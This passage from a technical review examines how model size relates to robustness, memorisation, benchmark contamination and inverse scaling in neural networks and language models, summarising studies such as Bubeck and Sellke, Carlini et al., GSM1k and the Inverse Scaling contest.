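With d = 100 and c = 1, a function with L = 1 has a probability below 10⁻²¹ of differing from its average by 1 or more. Such a function is nearly constant on typical inputs, so it has almost no chance of giving 1 for half of the examples and −1 for the rest. With L = 10, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the inequality rules out nothing. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that, in general, isoperimetry improves on a standard bound only when L is below √(d/c), which is 10 here.

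The chance that a particular function fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). If a model can represent N different functions, the chance that any of them fits is at most N times as large, so a fit is unlikely unless log N is at least about nd/L². With p parameters, log N is roughly proportional to p, apart from logarithmic factors. Substituting p for log N and rearranging gives the theorem's bound, that L must be at least about √(nd/p).

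This argument resembles the classical one for small models, since both count the functions that a network can represent. In the classical argument, a large count is a warning that the model may memorise noise. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the model has already fitted noise, and show that a large count is then necessary for it to be smooth.

### What the theorem permits

The formula gives a minimum for the Lipschitz constant, and a large model can exceed it. A network with 100,000 parameters could have a constant of 1 or of 1,000. Bubeck and Sellke show that a smooth solution exists for suitable data by placing a smooth bump around each training point, which takes n(d + 1) parameters, or 101,000 in the example. Ordinary training might produce a much steeper function of the same size. The theorem therefore shows that size is necessary for this kind of robustness but not sufficient.

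The conclusion also does not apply to small models that do not fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a designer could stop training once the error reaches the noise level, and that earlier experiments had found this to work. Copying a large network into a small one does not help if the copy still fits the noisy labels, because the copy faces almost the same limit as any other small model. The theorem did not apply to the successful 16-unit policy on the Cassie robot, because that policy copied the exact actions of a larger one and so its training targets contained no noise.

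The trade-off between size and smoothness also depends on how smoothness is measured. The Lipschitz constant reflects the steepest place anywhere in the input space, even if no realistic input falls there. A function can therefore fit the data and be almost flat on average but have a large Lipschitz constant. For two-layer networks, researchers have shown that another common measure of smoothness involves no trade-off with size.

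Bubeck and Sellke compare the theorem with the handwritten-digit experiments but call the comparison highly speculative. The 60,000 training pictures have 784 pixels each, but the pixels do not vary independently. If the pictures effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, nd is about 1 to 10 million. Networks in the experiments became robust at 200,000 to 3 million parameters, so the prediction is roughly the right size. However, the experiments measured accuracy on new pictures under attack, while the theorem concerns training error and smoothness. For ImageNet, the same reasoning suggests that good robust models would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. This estimate depends on a guess about the effective dimension of photographs, and reaching that size would not guarantee success.

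### Attacks on language models

The difference between defended and undefended models also appears in language tasks. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a study from the research organisation FAR AI, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) trained language models of many sizes to classify text, for example to recognise spam or decide whether a film review was positive. All the models came from the Pythia family and had similar designs and the same training text, so they differed mainly in size.

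Without defensive training, larger models tended to resist attacks better, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training sometimes mattered more than a tenfold difference in size. On the spam task, robustness barely changed between 100 million and 1 billion parameters.

Howe and colleagues then gave models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters up to 30 rounds of adversarial training, starting with 2,000 ordinary examples and adding 200 attacked ones in each round. Larger models improved in fewer rounds and, with one exception, ended up more robust. After ten rounds of training on film reviews, a stronger version of the attack succeeded about half the time against the smaller models, but less than 20% of the time against the larger ones. Against a different and stronger kind of attack, only the larger models showed clear benefits from their training.

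These comparisons gave every model the same number of rounds, but each round takes more computation for a larger model. With equal computation, a small model could train for many more rounds and might catch up. Similarly, the best network size for Zheng and colleagues' game agents depended on the available computation. Howe and colleagues leave the question open, but note that larger models have a clear advantage when attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them.

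The search models followed a similar pattern. Before adversarial training, their resistance to altered passages rose too unevenly with size for a smooth curve to fit. After adversarial training, Liu and colleagues could fit the power law, with an exponent of 1.14 for attacked searches and 0.87 for ordinary ones. On these figures, a model ten times larger would remove about 93% of the reducible loss under attack and 87% on ordinary searches. This is the opposite of their general conclusion that size helps ordinary performance more than robustness, although the fit was less exact for the attacked searches.

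*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compared reward models, which score the answers of other language models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. As far as the researchers knew, none had received adversarial training. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the most robust, and one type of attack succeeded more often as model size increased. These results show that a larger and more capable model can be easier to attack, though three models are too few to establish that a medium size is best.

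### A theory of learning from examples in the prompt

Language models can learn a new task from examples in their prompt without any change to their parameters, which is called in-context learning. In *Bigger Is Safer* (February 2026, revised July 2026), Zhang, Zhang and Liu claim to prove that larger models do this more robustly.

Their theory covers a transformer with a single simplified layer that learns linear regression. The prompt contains N examples with d features each, and the model predicts the output for a new input. An adversary can change the distribution of tasks by a distance of up to ρ. The main result is an upper bound on the worst expected loss R that such a change can cause:

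$$R_\rho\ \le\ R_0+C_1\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}+C_2\,\frac{\rho^2}{\sqrt N}+O\!\left(\frac1N\right)$$

R₀ is the loss without the adversary, C₁ and C₂ are constants, and m is the dimension of each attention head, the part of a transformer that compares different pieces of its input. Quadrupling m halves the second term. The researchers conclude that the largest shift a model can safely withstand grows in proportion to √m.

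The derivation does not establish that size causes this improvement. It begins from the result that the fully trained transformer makes the same predictions as ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat\beta=(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}X^{\top}y$$

X and y are the examples in the prompt, and λ depends only on the noise and on how widely the training tasks vary. Neither the formula nor the sensitivity bound derived from it contains m, so two transformers with different values of m that both matched ridge regression would make identical predictions and be equally robust. The factor √(d/m) enters later in the proof, as an assumption about how the model's sensitivity changes with size. A computer has checked the algebra, but this cannot justify the assumption.

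Even if the bound held as stated, it would not show that smaller models do worse, because Neal's caution about upper bounds applies here too. In that respect, the result is weaker than Bubeck and Sellke's theorem, which rules out smooth small models under its conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 existing language models by mislabelling some of the examples in the prompt. They measured the largest share of wrong labels at which each model stayed above 70% accuracy. The table shows the results for one family of models classifying text as safe or unsafe, averaged over three runs.

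| Parameters | Head dimension (m) | Tolerance with 4 examples | Tolerance with 8 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 64 | 37% | 44% |
| 1.5 billion | 128 | 40% | 51% |
| 3 billion | 128 | 60% | 59% |
| 7 billion | 128 | 57% | 47% |

Tolerance of wrong labels rose with model size up to 3 billion parameters and then fell. The researchers attribute the fall to the 7-billion-parameter model having fewer layers, but their proof covers only one layer. The exact percentages are also doubtful, because several exceed 50%, the highest share of wrong labels they describe testing.

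Across all 21 models, tolerance correlated at 0.90 with accuracy on correctly labelled prompts. Models that could not do the task even with correct labels had almost no tolerance, whatever their size. Much of the apparent benefit of size may therefore come from higher ordinary accuracy, as it did for the image classifiers on Miller and colleagues' line. To separate the effect of size from that of accuracy, the researchers would need to compare models of different sizes that do equally well when all the labels are correct.

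## Language models that memorise more, and tasks where larger ones do worse

A language model trains by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text, and it memorises some passages in the process. Larger models memorise more, but this is overfitting only if it makes them worse on new data. A model can reproduce a software licence word for word while its predictions for unfamiliar text keep improving.

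### Reciting the training text

Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, measured recitation by giving a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and checking whether it continued with exactly the next 50 tokens, or about 25 words. They mainly tested the GPT-Neo family, four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text.

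Their main sample deliberately included many passages that occur repeatedly in the Pile. On this sample, the share of passages a model could recite rose by 19 percentage points with each tenfold increase in model size. To check whether larger models were just better at guessing, the researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-2 models, which had trained on different text. A GPT-2 model completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%.

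Size mattered much less for typical passages. On a random sample with long prompts, the largest GPT-Neo model reproduced 7% of the passages and the smallest 4%, although the largest had 48 times as many parameters.

Differences in training data could outweigh differences in size. A 66-billion-parameter OPT model reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from their data, which also overlapped only partly with the Pile, so either difference could explain the result. In a cleaner comparison, between models with 1.5 billion parameters each, removing repeated strings before training cut the share reproduced from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that occurred fewer than 35 times in the original data. Designers can therefore reduce such copying by removing duplicates, without shrinking the model.

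In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of several sizes repeatedly on the same 103 million tokens to measure how much each memorised before overfitting began. They counted a token as memorised if the model ranked it first among all possible next tokens, and dated the start of overfitting to the first pass in which predictions for held-back text got worse. Larger models memorised the training text in fewer passes and had generally memorised more of it by the time overfitting began.

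This measure is accuracy on the training text, so it includes words that a model could predict without having seen the passage. Larger models predict such words better, which inflates their apparent memorisation. The result is still evidence against treating memorised text as a sign of overfitting, because the larger models fitted more of their training text before their predictions for new text got worse. It does not show how badly each model overfitted afterwards.

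### How much a parameter can store

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separated memorised details from general knowledge. They compared the trained model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language. Each model assigns a passage x a probability p(x), and an efficient code for the passage needs about −log₂ p(x) bits. The amount memorised is the number of bits that the trained model saves:

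$$\text{mem}(x)=\log_2\frac{\max\{p_{\text{trained}}(x),\,p_{\text{reference}}(x)\}}{p_{\text{reference}}(x)}$$

If the reference model gives a passage a probability of 1 in 1,024, encoding the passage takes 10 bits. If the trained model gives it a probability of 1 in 4, encoding it takes 2 bits, so the trained model has memorised 8 bits. The answer to a multiplication would add almost nothing to the memorised total if the reference model could work it out.

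To measure total capacity, the researchers trained small transformers on random sequences, which contain no general pattern to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits. As the number of sequences grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a million parameters can store about 5,100 sequences. Training with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

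The figure depends on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. Both studies found that capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. This supports one premise of the argument for small models, that a smaller network can memorise less.

Whether a smaller network also overfits less depends on how much data it has. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text without duplicates, the models memorised individual passages as long as they had room. Test loss rose as the dataset approached the model's capacity in size, then fell rapidly once the data exceeded it. The researchers suggest that a model with no room left has to save space by learning patterns that many passages share. With a small, fixed dataset, shrinking a model could therefore take it past the point where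 overfitting is worst. This may partly explain why Gülbahar and colleagues' larger language models stopped improving soonest when text was scarcest.

Most modern language models are far beyond that point. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 3.6 gigabytes, which is 0.05% of the text's size. Such a model can memorise only a tiny fraction of its training text, and the results on duplicates suggest that it is more likely to memorise repeated passages.

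### New questions for old benchmarks

Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to test models, are often public. If copies enter the training data, a model can recall memorised answers instead of working them out, and its score will overstate how well it handles new questions. Researchers can check for this kind of overfitting by writing new questions that closely resemble the old ones.

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8K, a popular benchmark of arithmetic word problems. They commissioned 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, and checked that the two sets were similar. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five succeeded 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems or 4.1 old ones. Two language models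 trained only on data from before 2021, when GSM8K came out, also did about equally well on both sets.

The worst models scored about 8% lower on the new problems. The Phi and Mistral families showed a drop at almost every size, while the most capable models of the time showed little or none. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop. The researchers doubt that its developers kept GSM8K out of the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a capable model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

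If two models have memorised every answer in GSM8K, both can score 100% on it. If one can solve 95% of similar new problems, it loses 5 points on them. If the other can solve 60%, it loses 40. A small drop on new questions therefore shows that a model depends little on memory for its score, but not that its training data excluded the test questions.

These results don't support the idea that smaller language models overfit benchmarks less. They are only weak evidence for the opposite, because the models also differed in training data and developer. A small model can also overfit and still be good for its size. Phi-2's accuracy was 6% lower on the new problems, but it solved over half of them, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters. *Excess Separability* (2026) also warns that a gap between old and new questions may arise because they are imperfectly matched,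 or because a model has adapted to the style of the old questions without memorising them.

A more recent test, MaxxBench, uses programming tasks. Lo and Lo made it by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from an existing benchmark. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated their comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop may come from the changes making tasks harder, rather than from memorisation. Two models from different developers also can't show whether size affects the drop.

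The same study found direct evidence of leaked tests. When the researchers let models keep writing after answering a question, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test, with their answers, although none of these were in its prompt. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%. When the researchers marked every leaked question as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last among four models. This correction is severe, because a model may be able to solve some of the memorised questions without having seen them.

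### Four causes of inverse scaling

A larger model can also score lower without having memorised a test. Researchers use the term inverse scaling when performance on a task falls steadily as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, ran a contest to find such tasks, received more than eighty entries and awarded third prizes to eleven. The models scored on these tasks came from several families, and the largest had 280 billion parameters. McKenzie and colleagues name four causes of inverse scaling.

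**Memorised text can override an instruction.** In the task Memo Trap, a prompt asks for an unusual ending to a familiar phrase, such as completing "Actions speak louder than" with "drums". A model that has memorised the proverb is likely to write "words" instead. A small model that has not learned the proverb has less of a tendency to make this mistake.

**A model can imitate flaws in its training data.** In the task Modus Tollens, a model must judge whether a conclusion follows from two statements. For example, if every dog in a house barks, and Rex does not bark, then Rex is not a dog in that house. The argument is valid, but people often reject arguments of this form. A model that predicts human writing more accurately may also reproduce more human mistakes.

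**A prompt can contain an easier task that distracts from the real one.** Into the Unknown tests whether a model can choose the information that would best explain an event. In one example, Aaron likes travelling and croissants but cancels a trip to Paris. The options are that he likes croissants, which the prompt has already stated, and that he has received an internship offer. Only the internship offer helps explain the cancellation, but a model that is good at matching words may choose the croissants.

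**Examples in the prompt can be correct but misleading.** In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a person was right to take a bet, given the odds. The correct answer depends on the bet's expected value, which is the sum of each possible gain or loss multiplied by its probability. The bets below are invented.

| Role in the prompt | Bet | Expected value | Outcome | Right to take it? |
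|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 90% chance to win $50, 10% to lose $20 | +$43 | Won | Yes |
| Example | 10% chance to win $5, 90% to lose $30 | −$26.50 | Lost | No |
| Question | 80% chance to win $100, 20% to lose $50 | +$70 | Lost | Yes |

Both examples fit the correct rule, but they also fit the simpler rule that a bet was right if it won. The simpler rule gives the wrong answer to the question. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models start at about chance level on this task and fall below it once their training takes around 10²² arithmetic operations. A small model that finds neither rule guesses and gets about half the answers right, so its higher score doesn't mean it understands bets better.

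Hindsight Neglect resembles Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the bird. But Waterbirds contains 240 exceptions that show which cue is right, and the Hindsight Neglect prompt contains none.

### Models with up to 540 billion parameters

Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on larger models, using Google's PaLM family at 1, 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. The largest was trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. As model size increased, scores still fell on four tasks, followed a U-shaped curve on six, falling and then rising, and rose throughout on one. The table shows nine of the tasks, grouped by cause.

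| Cause | Task | Effect of size in PaLM |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised text | Memo Trap | U-shaped |
| Memorised text | Resisting Correction | U-shaped |
| Memorised text | Redefine | Lower scores |
| Flaws in the data | Modus Tollens | U-shaped |
| Easier task | Negation QA | U-shaped |
| Easier task | Pattern Matching Suppression | Lower scores |
| Easier task | Into the Unknown | Lower scores |
| Misleading examples | Hindsight Neglect | U-shaped |
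| Misleading examples | Repetitive Algebra | Higher scores |

The fourth task on which larger models kept doing worse was Prompt Injection.

Wei and colleagues suggest that each of these tasks contains an easier distractor task. A small model can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, so it guesses and might get 50% of two-option questions right. A medium-sized model does the distractor task well, so it might score 20%. A large model can ignore the distractor, so its score recovers. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

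The largest model can still do poorly on a task with a U-shaped curve. On Resisting Correction and Modus Tollens, it scored about the same as the smallest model or worse. On Negation QA, even the best model was close to chance.

Changing the prompt helped more reliably than adding parameters. When Wei and colleagues put one solved example in the prompt, scores on all four remaining tasks became U-shaped or flat as model size increased. When the example also showed the reasoning step by step, scores on Into the Unknown and Pattern Matching Suppression rose steadily with size, and models of every size solved Modus Tollens almost perfectly. The larger models therefore had much of the ability they needed, but did not use it when given the original prompts.

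### Overfitting or the wrong objective

Most of these failures are not overfitting. Training rewards a language model for predicting what people write. After "Actions speak louder than", the next word is usually "words" in both new text and the training data, so a model that predicts it has generalised correctly. The prediction is wrong only because the user asked for something else. A model that reproduces common logical errors has also learned a real pattern in human writing. The smaller model does better on these tasks because it has learned its training objective less well, and the larger one would still predict held-back text more accurately.

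Hindsight Neglect is closer to overfitting, since the model draws too much from a few examples, but it does so while reading the prompt, without changing its parameters. The drop from GSM8K to GSM1k is a more direct sign of overfitting, because it compares familiar questions with new ones of the same kind. The results on duplicated text fall between the two. How often a passage appears is a peculiarity of the dataset, and larger models learn it more readily. However, Carlini and colleagues measured recitation, not whether it harmed predictions for new text.

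### Tests on newer models

Newer models seem to handle the contest's tasks better. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested nine of them on Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3, models that can reason at length before they answer. With more reasoning, scores mostly stayed level or rose, and on Resisting Correction they rose for all three models. Longer reasoning did lower accuracy on some of the study's own tasks. The study varied the length of the reasoning, not the size of the model, so it cannot show whether larger models still do worse on the contest's tasks.

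*On the Limits of Scale* (2026) found other exceptions when comparing smaller and larger open models that answer questions about images. The smaller model did better in a minority of comparisons, mainly on questions about several images at once, visual perception and some scientific subjects. The researchers then asked both models to reason step by step in 375 of these cases, and the smaller model's typical advantage disappeared. The smaller model kept a clear lead in 96 cases, and the larger model moved ahead in 101. Some of this change would be likely with any new prompt, because the researchers had picked cases in which the smaller model was ahead.

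Whether a larger model forecasts worse than a smaller one can depend on the scoring rule. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models scored better on forecasts of yes-or-no events but worse under a rule that scored the whole range of values a model considered possible, even though both scores came from the same outputs. The researchers attribute the worse scores to forecasts that commit too strongly to one outcome, and report that the problem persists in the most capable models.

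### Long answers and small models

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) attributes some of the failures of large models to long answers. This single-author preprint covers 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. Larger models did better on 715 of the problems. On another 115, or 7.7% of the total, models with up to 10 billion parameters beat those with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 percentage points.

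Hakim then gave these 115 problems to three small and four large models with different prompts. The standard prompt set no limit on length. The brief prompt asked for a short answer, such as a letter and one sentence, and the direct prompt asked for the answer alone.

| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Lead of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.4% | 40.2% | 44.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% | 14.8 points |
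| Direct | 69.5% | 61.7% | 7.8 points |

The brief prompt cut the large models' typical answer from 197 tokens to 78 and raised their accuracy by 26 points. Hakim concludes that large models make errors because they write too much, and that standard prompts hide some of their abilities.

The design does not rule out other explanations. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them. Any new prompt changes some answers, and most changes on these problems will help the large models. The large models in the prompt experiment also started with an unusually large deficit, so Hakim describes the reduction as an upper bound.

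The format of the answers may also have affected the scores. For multiple-choice questions, the brief prompt asked for a letter, but the standard prompt did not. The scoring program looked for a letter and marked an answer wrong if it found none. It also stopped every answer at 512 tokens, which could cut off a long one before its conclusion. Hakim checked 200 random answers and found that the program had read 98.5% correctly, but it may have done worse on large models' long answers to these particular problems.

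BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, partly tests whether the brief prompt helped elsewhere by clarifying the answer format, because its standard prompt already told models to answer only "Yes" or "No". On BoolQ, the brief prompt did not reduce the small models' lead, which went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim attributes this to the questions needing more reasoning about the passage, but it could also mean that most of the improvement elsewhere came from clearer format instructions. The arithmetic problems are some evidence against that second explanation, because their brief prompt added no request for a particular format, yet a 13-point lead for small models became a 7.7-point lead for large ones. However, only 13 of the 115 problems were of this kind.

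The division by size is also unclear. Hakim refers to eleven models with at least 70 billion parameters but lists only four, and two of the "large" models in the prompt experiment had 32 and 67 billion. The latter is listed as a base model, without the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions. A better test would select problems using one group of models, try the prompts on another, and ask for the same answer format every time.
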